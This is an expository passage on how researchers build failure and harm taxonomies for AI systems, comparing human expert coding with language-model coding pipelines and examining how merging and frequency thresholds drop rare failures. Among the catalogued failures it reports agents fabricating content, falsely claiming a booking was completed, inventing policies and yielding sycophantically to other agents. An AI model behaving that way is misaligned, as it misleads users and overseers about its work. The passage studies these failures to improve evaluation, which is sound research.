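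In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) used surveys and focus groups with trans and nonbinary people to build a harm taxonomy for language models. Outsiders might have struggled to build it from model outputs alone. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, which drew on its researchers' own knowledge of the trans community, found that anti-trans sentiment in chatbots' answers was often subtle and hard to interpret without such knowledge.

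*Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) collected 430 experiences of bias from 103 queer people in Germany. The most common included hearing that being queer is a phase or a sign of confusion (27 mentions) and that they only wanted attention or were following a trend (20).

Even when researchers survey people, a test's format can exclude some of their answers. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a Dutch test for anti-LGBTQ stereotypes, added 22 stereotypes from a survey of 43 queer people. Respondents also described other new biases, but the team left these out because they did not fit the test's sentence templates.

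### One expert or a varied panel

Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert rather than recruit a panel. This "benevolent dictator" listens to others but has the final word on quality, which avoids conflicting labels and long arguments over definitions. The expert also has knowledge of users that no written guideline fully captures, and a company that outsources the reading loses the link between seeing a failure and knowing how to fix it. Husain and Shankar suggest that if a product needs five experts to judge a single interaction, its scope may be too broad.

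They make exceptions for large organisations and for products that serve several cultures, and they want a reviewer who knows the users' language and social norms. They base this advice on their teaching and consulting experience and present it as opinion about what usually works.

One of their examples of a suitable expert is a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately rated 360 chatbot replies on eight scales. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide,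 self-harm and psychosis than about those on ADHD.

The psychiatrists agreed least on how well a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 because they did not say outright that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, and gave only scores of 3, 4 and 5. With a pass mark of 3, the stricter psychiatrist would fail at least 92% of the replies and the more lenient one would fail none. If each were the only coder, the stricter psychiatrist would probably put "does not disclose that it is an AI" at the top of a failure taxonomy, while the more lenient one might leave it out.

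Jafari and colleagues chose the three psychiatrists partly for their different specialties and approaches, so three chosen at random might agree more. Still, interviews showed that each had a consistent reason for their ratings, and more practice with the scales would not necessarily have changed their minds. Averaging one psychiatrist's 2 with another's 4 would produce a standard that neither holds.

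A company that has one expert do the coding gets a consistent standard and can act on it the same day. But it misses the failures that this expert doesn't recognise, and without a second set of labels it can't tell how much the list depends on the choice of expert. This can be a reasonable trade-off for a team fixing its own product, which can hear from users and revise the list. It is harder to defend for a published harm taxonomy, because other people will use the list as a checklist without knowing which judgments went into it.

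A panel is more likely to notice a harm that only some people recognise, and it shows where they disagree. It also costs more. The 637 raters behind DIVE received $22.50 each, over $14,000 in total, for 1,000 images. A panel also lacks a single clear standard, so someone has to decide how to combine the judgments, and a majority vote can discard the views the panel was meant to add. Opening a draft to public comment, as AIAAIC did with its harm taxonomy, brings in more views, but only from people who hear about it and have time to respond.

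For a small team, a compromise that takes less work is to have two or three people with different backgrounds take open notes on the same few dozen traces before one expert takes over. Husain and Shankar recommend that engineers and product managers start together. For a mental health chatbot, one of the first readers could be someone who has used such a chatbot in a crisis.

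## Language models as coders

Coding 2,000 traces at the pace of the human coders for *AgentRx* would take one person more than 700 hours. Lu and colleagues had language models build whole codebooks for $0.74 to $1.91 each, cheap enough to repeat the process several times and compare the results. Models now help to make both failure and harm taxonomies. Five models coded records for DEFT, the taxonomy of failures in AI research agents. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) combined human-led inductive coding with AI analysis of 21 interviews to list the harms of forecasting.

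A language model that creates categories is harder to check than one that applies a finished taxonomy, because its categories can differ from a person's without either set being wrong.

### How a pipeline of models builds a taxonomy

AutoTraceGT, the system that Lu and colleagues built, divides grounded theory into steps and gives each one to a language model with its own instructions:

1. The first model does the open coding. It reads one trace in chunks of 50 messages, carrying a short memo from each chunk to the next, and labels each stretch of behaviour. The label has to name a kind of behaviour and not just the action. If an agent requests the same directory three times, "re-examines same ground without advancing" is acceptable and "requests directory listing repeatedly" is not. The instructions also ban technical terms such as "hallucination", and any code that the model could have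 written before it read the trace.
2. After a batch of 30 traces, a second model does the axial coding. It groups the codes into categories, defines each one, lists the codes that support it and describes how the categories relate. It can leave a code ungrouped.
3. A third model manages the codebook. It compares each new category with the existing ones and decides whether to add it, merge it, split a category or flag a problem. The policy is "merge first", so a new category joins an existing one whenever a compatible match exists. The manager logs every decision with a reason.
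4. The system then draws another batch and repeats the first three steps. It stops when additions make up less than 20% of the manager's decisions in two batches running.
5. A final model picks a core category and writes an explanation of why the traces fail, using only the codebook and the log.

The stopping rule can end the reading very early. One codebook for τ-bench, the customer service test, was finished after three batches, or about 90 of the 1,980 traces. Three batches is the minimum, because the first has no categories to merge with. A failure that occurs in 1% of traces has a 40% chance of not appearing in 90 random ones. A codebook for programming tasks took six batches, which lowers that chance to 16%.

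Lu and colleagues chose 20% because it was the smallest threshold at which runs on every dataset finished within a reasonable budget. Most runs ended below that threshold, and in 12 runs on programming tasks, the median share of additions at the end was 5.6%. With a threshold of 10%, however, GPT-4.1-mini would have had to read seven more batches on average. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not the same as saturation in grounded theory.

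The design also allows theoretical sampling. In a trial, this reduced the number of categories that had only a handful of examples, but it took longer to reach the stopping point, so the main results use random batches.

### Comparison with lists made by people

Lu and colleagues evaluated the output on 200 failed traces that another group's experts had already coded. The traces come from ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), GAIA (questions for a general assistant, often involving web research) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). They used GPT-5-mini to build the new codebooks and GPT-5 to judge which of the new categories matched the experts'.

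| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in the human list | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Categories from AutoTraceGT | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Recall (human categories that AutoTraceGT covered) | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Precision (AutoTraceGT categories with a human match) | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Traces whose human explanation fits an AutoTraceGT category | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the listed categories (73.7% of 11 is about 8.1), so they are best treated as approximate. The repeated batches seem to help, since recall was only 55% to 64% when the same model wrote its list in one pass from as many traces as fit into a single prompt.

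Some of the unmatched categories make distinctions that the human lists did not. On ALFWorld, some agents took no valid action when the task required one. The experts had categories for invalid and impossible actions, but both apply only when the agent tried something. On WebShop, the experts' "inefficient plan" covered several kinds of waste, including agents that alternated between turning pages and starting again without learning anything from either.

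On GAIA, some agents announced a new plan and then carried on as before. The experts' scheme assigned each failure to one component of the agent, such as planning, so it had no category for a gap between planning and action. A person who wasn't using that scheme could probably have named this failure too, so the example is better evidence against fixed schemes than against human coders.

Low precision could also mean that the model made up categories. To check, two graduate students with AI backgrounds reviewed all 17 unmatched categories alongside excerpts from the traces. Both judged all 17 to be real behaviours, and they agreed that 14 were related to failure. For each of the other three, at least one student considered the behaviour neutral. The students could read the memos in which the model had justified its codes, which may have made them more willing to accept the categories.

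This audit could not reveal failures that the model had overlooked. AutoTraceGT missed about a quarter of the human categories on ALFWorld and GAIA, and on GAIA its categories failed to cover the experts' explanation for 42% of the traces. The true overlap may be slightly higher, because GPT-5 judged matches strictly. The same two students checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with each other on 87. Of those 87 decisions, they overturned seven non-matches and one match.

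### Fewer and broader categories

The manager's log shows that, on programming tasks, the category "edit application errors" grew from nine supporting codes to 84 over ten versions of the codebook, as the manager merged ten proposed categories into it. By then it covered edits to the wrong file, duplicated insertions and broken syntax, which a developer would probably fix in different ways. Lu and colleagues make the same complaint about the experts' "inefficient plan". A reader can at least use the log to find the merged proposals and separate them again.

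They also tested whether the merge-first policy caused the decline in additions. They reran the later steps on the programming traces, telling the model to treat adding and merging equally and turning off early stopping. The average share of additions rose only slightly, from 12.5% to 12.9%, so the policy probably doesn't create the appearance of saturation. But the codebook grew from 20 categories to 26, and some of that growth may have come from turning off early stopping.

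The two codebooks are nearly identical by the paper's measure, with a similarity of 0.957, compared with about 0.79 for unrelated codebooks. The measure turns each codebook's categories into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and compares the averages. Splitting one category into two similar ones hardly changes an average, so a high score doesn't show that both codebooks draw the same distinctions.

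The difference can be much larger. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (Jeldtoft and Yousef, 2026) uses interviews about family life in Denmark between the 1950s and 1970s. A researcher coded 291 interview segments and arranged the codes into 19 themes, the largest of which held 54 codes, about a seventh of the total. A small open model, Mistral 7B, coded the same segments and produced 10 themes, the largest of which held 148 codes, almost a third of the model's total.

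The model created its first themes from a random batch of 12 codes. It then went through the remaining codes one at a time, assigning each to an existing theme or setting it aside. Whenever 20 codes had been set aside, the model looked at 12 of them and could add themes only for patterns that the existing ones did not cover. Jeldtoft and Yousef suggest that this procedure causes early consolidation, in which the first themes absorb codes that might otherwise have formed new ones. One of the themes, "Struggles in Education", includes a code about children's limited access to healthcare.

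They did not test this explanation, and others are possible. Mistral 7B is far weaker than current models, and a second researcher might have made 12 themes or 30. Nobody rated the quality of the themes, so the broader ones are not necessarily worse. Experts did rate the justifications for individual codes on five segments, giving the model's 3.80 out of 5 and the researchers' 2.73. A team that reads only these justifications could easily miss a problem in how the codes were grouped into themes. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) warn that relying too much on automation can cause a "premature closure of interpretation".

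If early categories shape later ones, changing the order of the records should change the list. Lu and colleagues ran AutoTraceGT on ALFWorld with three versions of the open-coding instructions and two trace orders for each. All six codebooks had between 16 and 20 categories, and those that differed in trace order were about as similar (0.929) as those that differed in instructions (0.932). This is some evidence against a strong order effect, at least for a stronger model that reads in batches of 30, but the similarity measure has the weakness described above. Changing the model may matter more. On programming traces, Gemini 3 Flash produced a median of 11 categories, compared with 20 in the GPT-5-mini codebook used for the merge-first test.

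A pipeline can also generate all its codes before consolidating them, as AdaMAST does in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026). It generates codes under three fixed headings (the system, the roles within it and the subject matter), then removes duplicates and repairs gaps. Across 203 taxonomies, the median size fell from 24 codes to 20, and 15 taxonomies grew. Using a language model therefore doesn't have to lead to heavy merging, though nothing here shows that AdaMAST's distinctions are better.

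### Checking a model's labels against experts'

Several of the MAST researchers built AdaMAST because a fixed list of failures can't cover every system. MAST has no code for a programming agent that picks the wrong family of algorithm, or for a science agent whose derivation is numerically consistent but breaks a physical law. AdaMAST therefore makes a new taxonomy for each system from that system's traces. The method is only partly inductive, because a model first suggests likely failures for the system and its subject area, and the pipeline then keeps those that the traces support.

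Two lists from different domains shared, on average across six domains, only 14% of the codes that appeared in either. When Cemri and colleagues reduced the lists to general failures, such as loops and formatting errors, the overlap rose to 50%. The practical gain from a tailored list may still be small. One agent that paused to check its work against AdaMAST's codes solved 35 of 50 programming tasks, compared with 34 when it used MAST.

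To test whether people would recognise the codes, Cemri and colleagues used TRAIL, a set of 117 GAIA traces that four software engineers had annotated with 20 categories of their own. AdaMAST produced 29 codes without seeing those annotations, and a panel of four models applied the codes to the traces. The panel agreed with the engineers at a kappa of 0.725 on three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system errors), but at only about 0.34 on the 20 specific categories. The specific categories are much more useful for deciding what to repair.

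The translation between the lists explains part of that drop. In another step, a model matched each new code to the closest expert category, and it put six codes under "incorrect problem identification". Such matching can lose finer distinctions, and a code that fits two expert categories can be assigned to the wrong one.

The same panel agreed with the experts less when it applied the experts' own 20 categories, even on the broad areas (0.516, against 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes under the same conditions). Cemri and colleagues treat this as evidence that their codes capture human judgments well. It may also mean that models find definitions written by a model easier to apply. The 0.682 figure comes from counting a category as present if at least one of the four models reported it. When at least two had to report it, the figure fell to 0.500.

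Deductive coding gives a cleaner test of how well models read, because the person and the model use the same codes. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) used 263 unpublished comments in which computer science students explained why a piece of software did or didn't look vulnerable. Four human annotators had marked which codes applied to each comment. The study then tested four models from 2025 as replacements for each annotator in turn, on nine of those codes.

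| | Accuracy | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 0.61 |

The accuracy looks good because most codes don't apply to most comments. If a code applies to 20% of comments, a model that never assigns it is right 80% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

The models did best when the comment stated the answer outright. DeepSeek scored 0.82 and Qwen 0.85 on judging whether the student had found no vulnerability. No model exceeded 0.44 on judging whether an answer was unclear. Some errors came from reading words too literally. For example, one student wrote that, by elimination, no other lines seemed vulnerable, and DeepSeek marked the comment as discussing a specific vulnerability. This suggests that models will apply a failure category like "reports the wrong number" more reliably than one like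 "gives a misleading impression".

Adding definitions and examples to the instructions raised the average kappa only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.42. Adding the other annotators' labels lowered it to 0.35, and clarifying some borderline cases brought it back to 0.42.

The average kappa of 0.97 that Camporese and colleagues report for human annotators is not a fair target for the models, because it measures agreement with a reviewer who checked the annotator's existing labels. This usually produces more agreement than coding from scratch. The models also had to fill in whole spreadsheets through chat interfaces, and the team excluded some other models for returning the wrong number of rows. Newer models would probably do better. However, the final test used only comments on which the humans agreed, so these models struggled with the easier cases.

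### What agreement among models can show

AdaMAST uses agreement among four models to decide whether a taxonomy is ready. The models label five traces that were not used to build it, discuss their differences and vote. If their average kappa on the broad areas is below 0.75, the system edits the taxonomy and tries again, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows that models can apply the codes consistently, not that the codes are correct.

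In the TRAIL results, pairs of models agreed with each other on the specific categories at kappas between 0.59 and 0.79, but each model agreed with the experts at only 0.30 to 0.33. The models had discussed their labels first, which tends to raise agreement between them, and translating between the category lists lowered every model's agreement with the experts. Still, a team without expert labels would have seen only the higher figures.

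Models also share errors on questions that have a known answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

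*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. None of these studies tested inductive coding, which has no answer key. But when a model misreads a legal question or a trace, it may in either case be repeating something it learned from similar text.

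Shared blind spots limit what extra coders can add. Suppose that each model overlooks 40% of the kinds of failure in a set of traces. If five models overlook them independently, the chance that all five miss a given kind is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. Now suppose that a share $s$ of the kinds is invisible to every model, and that each model independently misses any other kind with probability $u$. The chance that all $k$ models miss a kind of failure is then

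$$P(\text{all miss}) = s + (1-s)u^k.$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $u \approx 0.14$, each model still overlooks 40%, but five models together overlook 30%. A hundred models would do no better, because the share overlooked can't fall below $s$. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $s$ for failure coding.

Choosing models from different companies may help less than expected. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on estimation questions and found that errors were not distinguishably more correlated within model families than across them. In the TRAIL test, a mixed panel agreed with the experts better than four copies of GPT-5.4 did when one report was enough to count a category (0.682 against 0.625). When three of the four had to report it, the mixed panel did much worse (0.307 against 0.563). Different models notice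 some different failures, but requiring three reports discards most of that benefit.

Agreement between models is better evidence that a codebook depends on the traces. Lu and colleagues had four GPT models build codebooks for the same datasets, and found that codebooks for the same traces resembled each other more than codebooks for different traces did. If the models had just been listing familiar failures, the choice of traces should have mattered much less. But a failure that every GPT model overlooks would be missing from all the codebooks. The Gemini runs covered only one dataset, and Lu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out biases shared by all leading models. They recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

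Researchers can also test a codebook against agents' outcomes. Lu and colleagues used theirs to predict from the first half of a trace whether the agent would fail. With all four models tested, AutoTraceGT's categories predicted failure better than categories from a simpler prompt on programming tasks, but worse on τ-bench. A codebook can also be useful for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. When Cemri and colleagues used failure codes to pick the best of five attempts at computer tasks, codes from Olympiad mathematics did about as well for one agent as codes from the tasks themselves (74.2% against 73.0%). The selection software could ignore unhelpful codes and rely on general signals such as error counts.

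A more direct test would be to plant known failures in otherwise successful traces and see which ones each model reports without being given a list. The share that every model misses would give a rough estimate of $s$. People with different backgrounds should choose the failures.

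## Merging codes and discarding rare ones

Coders usually produce far more codes than a usable taxonomy can hold. The five language models that coded records for DEFT, a taxonomy of failures in AI research agents, together produced 1,568 codes, and the finished taxonomy has 14 categories. Researchers shorten the list by merging similar codes and discarding rare ones, so a failure that a coder recorded can still be missing from the taxonomy.

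### Twenty failures of a booking assistant

Suppose a coder finds 20 failures in the logs of a travel-booking assistant, and the team plans to merge the codes into three categories:

| Code | Failures | Planned category |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 5 | Booking errors |
| Wrong airport | 3 | Booking errors |
| Double booking | 2 | Booking errors |
| Invented policy | 4 | False statements |
| False claim of completion | 4 | False statements |
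| Another customer's data revealed | 2 | Privacy leaks |

The team also sets a frequency threshold of three, so it discards anything that occurred fewer than three times. The result depends on which step comes first:

| | Merge, then discard | Discard, then merge |
|---|---|---|
| Booking errors | 10 | 8 |
| False statements | 8 | 8 |
| Privacy leaks | Discarded | Discarded |

Double booking and the privacy leak each occurred twice. If the team merges codes before discarding rare ones, it keeps double booking by combining it with two codes that occurred more often. It loses the privacy leak in either order, because no other code is similar enough to merge with it. A frequency threshold is therefore most likely to remove failures that are unlike the others.

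Discarding rare codes also changes the percentages. Booking errors make up 50% of the original 20 failures, but 56% of the 18 that remain when merging is done before discarding. Moving the two leaks to a residual category instead would keep the total at 20 and let readers see that other failures occurred.

Neither ranking is reliable with only 18 failures. If booking errors and false statements were equally common, a sample of that size would still split 10 to 8 or more unevenly 81% of the time.

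The threshold itself is also sensitive to luck. If a code accounts for a share $p$ of all failures, and the team discards codes that occur fewer than $t$ times among $n$ failures, the chance of losing it is

$$P(\text{discarded}) = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With $t = 1$ this is $(1-p)^n$, the chance of never seeing the failure. With $t = 3$ and $n = 20$, a code that accounts for 15% of all failures, as "wrong airport" does here, has a 40% chance of falling below the threshold. At 10%, the chance is 68%. If a failure occurs in 0.5% of records, a coder needs about 1,260 records for a 95% chance of seeing it at least three times, compared with 598 for seeing it at least once.

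Three occurrences may also come from one source. The 1,196 GitHub failures in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* came from 467 bug reports and code changes, 301 of which contributed more than one failure. The team merged repeated descriptions of the same event, so a long discussion of one fault did not inflate the count. But three separate faults of the same type in one bug report could still meet a threshold of three. Counting reports instead of failures would be stricter.

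### What counts as the same failure

"Booking errors" and "false statements" group the codes by the kind of mistake. Suppose the team also learns that the double bookings and the false claims of completion have the same cause, which is that the assistant doesn't check what the booking system did with its request. It sometimes assumes that the request failed and books again, and sometimes assumes that it worked and tells the customer so. The team could then group the codes in several other ways:

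| Merge codes that share | Largest resulting category | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | "Wrong date" and "wrong airport" | 8 |
| A cause | Doesn't check the booking system (double booking, false claim of completion) | 6 |
| A remedy | Ask the customer to confirm before paying (wrong date, wrong airport, double booking) | 10 |
| A victim | Harms the customer who is booking (everything except the leak) | 18 |

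Merging codes by wording is the easiest to automate, but it would probably miss the shared cause. Merging by remedy helps the assistant's maintainers. Merging by victim suits a harm taxonomy, and it separates the leak from everything else because the leak harms someone who wasn't using the assistant. A threshold of three would still remove the leak.

The two leaks could be kept under a different cause. If the assistant sometimes opens the wrong booking record, that might explain both the leaks and a few of the wrong dates. The leaks would then count towards a category called "opens wrong record", but readers would not learn from that name that customers' data got out.

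*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* uses explicit rules to merge labels that refer to the same mechanism and to keep similar-looking failures separate if they differ in cause, in the signal that reveals them or in the remedy. Any one of these differences is enough, which helps explain how the taxonomy reached 65 types. AutoTraceGT has the opposite default, which is to merge first.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) merges categories that overlap conceptually, reducing more than 60 named categories from 27 papers to six clusters. For example, it combines invented function names with the wrong number of function calls (a function is a tool that the agent can use) because it treats both as failures to identify the right tool. The two errors have different remedies, though. Checking each name against the list of available functions would catch an invented name, but not an agent that calls a real function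 three times instead of two.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* also notes that MAST's three top-level groups map closely onto two of its clusters, and treats such convergence between separate research teams as evidence that the taxonomy is valid. But MAST's failure modes were among the 60 categories used to form the clusters, so some of the match was inevitable.

### From 1,568 codes to 14 categories

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* reports how many of DEFT's codes remained after each round. A language model first wrote an analysis of what went wrong in each run. Five models from different companies then read the run and the analysis and attached codes, reusing an existing code if one matched. The team divided the agents into groups A and B, consolidated each model's codes separately, then combined the five models' codes within each group, and finally combined the two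 groups' codes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 197 → 21 | 477 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 125 → 21 | 214 → 17 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 19 → 12 | 364 → 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17 → 11 | 109 → 17 |
| Grok 4 | 17 → 8 | 29 → 16 |
| Sum over coders | 375 → 73 | 1,193 → 76 |
| After combining coders | 39 | 29 |
| After combining groups | 51 (both groups) | |

The first round removed 90% of the 1,568 initial codes. It compared each coder's codes only with that coder's other codes, so the reduction did not come from merging the many duplicates between coders, who worked on the same runs. In group B, DeepSeek started with 16 times as many codes as Grok but ended with fewer.

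Each round had two steps. An embedding model turned every code into a vector, and software compared the vectors $a$ and $b$ of each pair by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Pairs at 0.6 or above were candidates for merging. A language model decided whether to merge them and wrote the new name and description. It never saw pairs below 0.6, even if the two failures had the same cause.

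The second step discarded codes that occurred too rarely. The appendix calls the cutoff a "frequency pruning threshold", $\tau_{\text{freq}}$, but gives no value. A reader therefore can't tell how many of the 465 codes that DeepSeek lost in group B were merged into broader codes and how many were deleted. If most were one-off observations, thresholds of two and five could give very different results.

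The procedure merges similar codes before discarding rare ones. In the travel example, this order kept double booking from being discarded. It protects a rare code only if the merged code keeps the counts of both originals. The published pseudocode gives the merging model only names and descriptions, and doesn't specify what happens to the counts.

Language models and three human experts then reduced the 51 codes to 14 categories over three rounds, considering relationships such as cause, function and sequence. The rarest category, Limited Analytical Scope, accounts for 0.90% of failures, so the process kept some uncommon types.

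The last step put the 14 categories into three groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation) that roughly follow the stages of a research task. The headline result, that generation accounts for the largest share of failures (38.76%, against 33.10% for retrieval), depends on this grouping. Almost half of the generation failures are fabricated content (18.95% of all failures). The paper's analysis links fabrication to poor retrieval, possibly because agents that find no evidence make some up. Counting fabrication as a retrieval failure would raise retrieval to 52.05% and cut generation to 19.81%. The correlation doesn't prove that poor retrieval causes fabrication, but a developer would draw quite different conclusions about what to fix from the two groupings.

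### Starting with other people's categories

The coders in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* started with a codebook that contained seed concepts based on two earlier papers, one of which introduced MAST. The paper nonetheless presents its method as a way to avoid the biases and omissions of relying only on intuition or earlier papers.

The appendix lists three seeds. One, Failure to Understand Requirements, has the same definition as the final category except that "agent" became "system". Another, about agents that write from memory when they should search, closely resembles the final category Insufficient External Information Acquisition. The third, about ignoring the required format, is close to Content Specification Deviation. These three final categories together account for about 38% of the failures.

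The seeds may have survived because they describe real and common failures. But they also had an advantage because the coders had to try to match each new observation to an existing code before creating a new one. A seed could collect occurrences from the first run onwards, while a new idea might appear under several names, each too rare to pass the threshold. A fairer test would be to add a plausible decoy seed for a failure that these agents can't have, and check whether it survives.

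None of the three seeds describes fabricated content, which became the largest category, so the seeds did not determine the whole taxonomy. DEFT's coding is best described as mixed, and the case for calling it inductive is strongest for the categories that had no seed.

*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) relied much more on existing categories. It studied harms from "vibe coding", in which people without programming skills describe a website and a language model builds it. The researchers selected 26 harm categories from four earlier frameworks, and three of them looked for each category in the steps of the process and in 63 sources, 50 of which were blog posts, forum threads and similar material. Over three rounds, they removed categories that did not fit, combined less frequent ones and added new codes. The final taxonomy has seven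 types of harm, divided into 20 subtypes.

Merging less frequent categories preserves more detail than deleting them, because a rare harm can remain as a named subtype. For example, copyright violations are a subtype of "technical and professional harms", alongside bad code and the cost of launching a faulty site.

The removed categories are harder to assess because Shin and colleagues don't list them. The six categories in one of the four frameworks include malicious use and environmental harm, but neither appears among the final types or subtypes. Someone could use these tools to build a convincing phishing site, but malicious use may have been outside the study's scope, since it focuses on inexperienced creators and most of its subtypes describe harm to them or their colleagues. Malicious use may also have been rare in the sources, since people who build phishing sites seldom blog about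 them. A list of removed categories with a reason for each would show whether either explanation is right.

### Small clusters and privacy

Some systems leave out rare categories to protect people. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. One model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model names the clusters and arranges them under broader headings.

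Clio keeps a cluster only if it exceeds a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of accounts, so it would discard a cluster of hundreds of conversations from one account. Anthropic explains that a rare topic might be specific to one person, so even a short description could expose them.

Clio also has a target for the number of headings, which works differently from a frequency threshold. With $n_{\text{base}}$ clusters at the bottom, $n_{\text{top}}$ headings at the top and $L$ levels, each level has

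$$\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

times as many entries as the level below. In an example that Tamkin and colleagues use to estimate costs, 100,000 conversations produce 1,000 clusters, then 100 broader ones, then 10. Every cluster has to go under some heading, so a rare topic still counts but may lose its name. In a test on artificial conversations, many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". If the travel team allowed only two categories and no threshold, the privacy leak would likewise have to join booking errors or false statements.

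Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but very consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to accounts. Even then, clustering works best when a pattern repeats. For example, Clio found a large group of accounts that were all generating keywords for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own.

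Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and its own teams still use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. They received cluster descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the tool drops some small clusters and merges others, so a published cluster may combine distinct activities. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, after privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, although they couldn't identify any user. With a higher minimum, future datasets will probably show even less about rare uses.

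Anthropic also advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a cluster's name tends to reflect its most worrying conversations. Anthropic recommends estimating frequency with a fixed set of categories and using the open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) sorts 2,000 records into 10 clusters, adds random noise to each cluster's size, and releases no summary of a cluster if the result is below 50, or 2.5% of the records. The noise makes it hard to work out whether a particular record was included, but it also means that a cluster of 49 might get a summary while a cluster of 51 doesn't.

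Protecting privacy is a better reason to withhold a rare category than keeping the taxonomy tidy. A detailed account of the travel assistant's two leaks could expose the same customers again. But someone inside the company should still see the leaks, and outsiders should not treat a missing category as evidence that the harm doesn't occur.

### Keeping a rare category because it is severe

A frequency threshold gives a wrong date the same weight as a leaked passport number. Suppose that each of the two leaks costs $5,000 to put right and each of the other 18 failures costs $100. The leaks would then account for 85% of the total cost, yet the threshold would remove them. Even at $1,000 each, the leaks would account for more than half of the total.

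*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a frequent tool error from which a coding agent recovers may deserve less attention than a rare error about who or what caused a result, if the rare error invalidates a whole evaluation. The book also warns that, with only one run per task, two categories of similar size may swap ranks when someone repeats the runs.

The simplest remedy is to keep a code if it meets the frequency threshold or if any of its cases is severe enough. Severity is difficult to judge, since raters can differ as much as the DisaBench annotators did. A team can limit this problem by choosing the severity cut-off before it knows which codes might be discarded, and by asking people whom the failure could affect to rate its severity.

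Thresholds have a legitimate use in removing the coder's mistakes. A code that occurs once among hundreds may be a misreading, especially if a language model wrote it. But rereading the record is a better check than waiting for a second case, and rereading only two leaks takes a few minutes.

Corbin and Strauss expect a concept to recur, which suits a theory of how a system usually fails. But a checklist for deciding whether a system is safe to release has to include what can go wrong, even if it has happened only once.

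### The case for a short list

Merging has real advantages. A coder can keep 14 definitions in mind much more easily than 65, and coders tend to agree more on broad categories, which gives teams another reason to merge. Broad categories also fill up faster. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a taxonomy with 6 top-level categories, 11 below them and 26 specific labels at the bottom, applied to 3,211 failed runs. Its researchers drew random samples to see how much of the taxonomy each one contained:

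| Runs sampled | Share of the 17 broader categories found | Share of the 26 specific labels found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80.8% |
| 200 | All found at 50 | 91.9% |
| 500 | All found at 50 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | All found at 50 | 99.2% |

A team that can read only 50 runs could therefore use the broader categories, but would miss about five of the specific labels. The slowest to appear include misread tool output and sycophancy, in which an agent gives in to another's view. The test somewhat overstates how well small samples work, because the labels already existed. Someone inventing categories from 50 runs might have come up with different ones.

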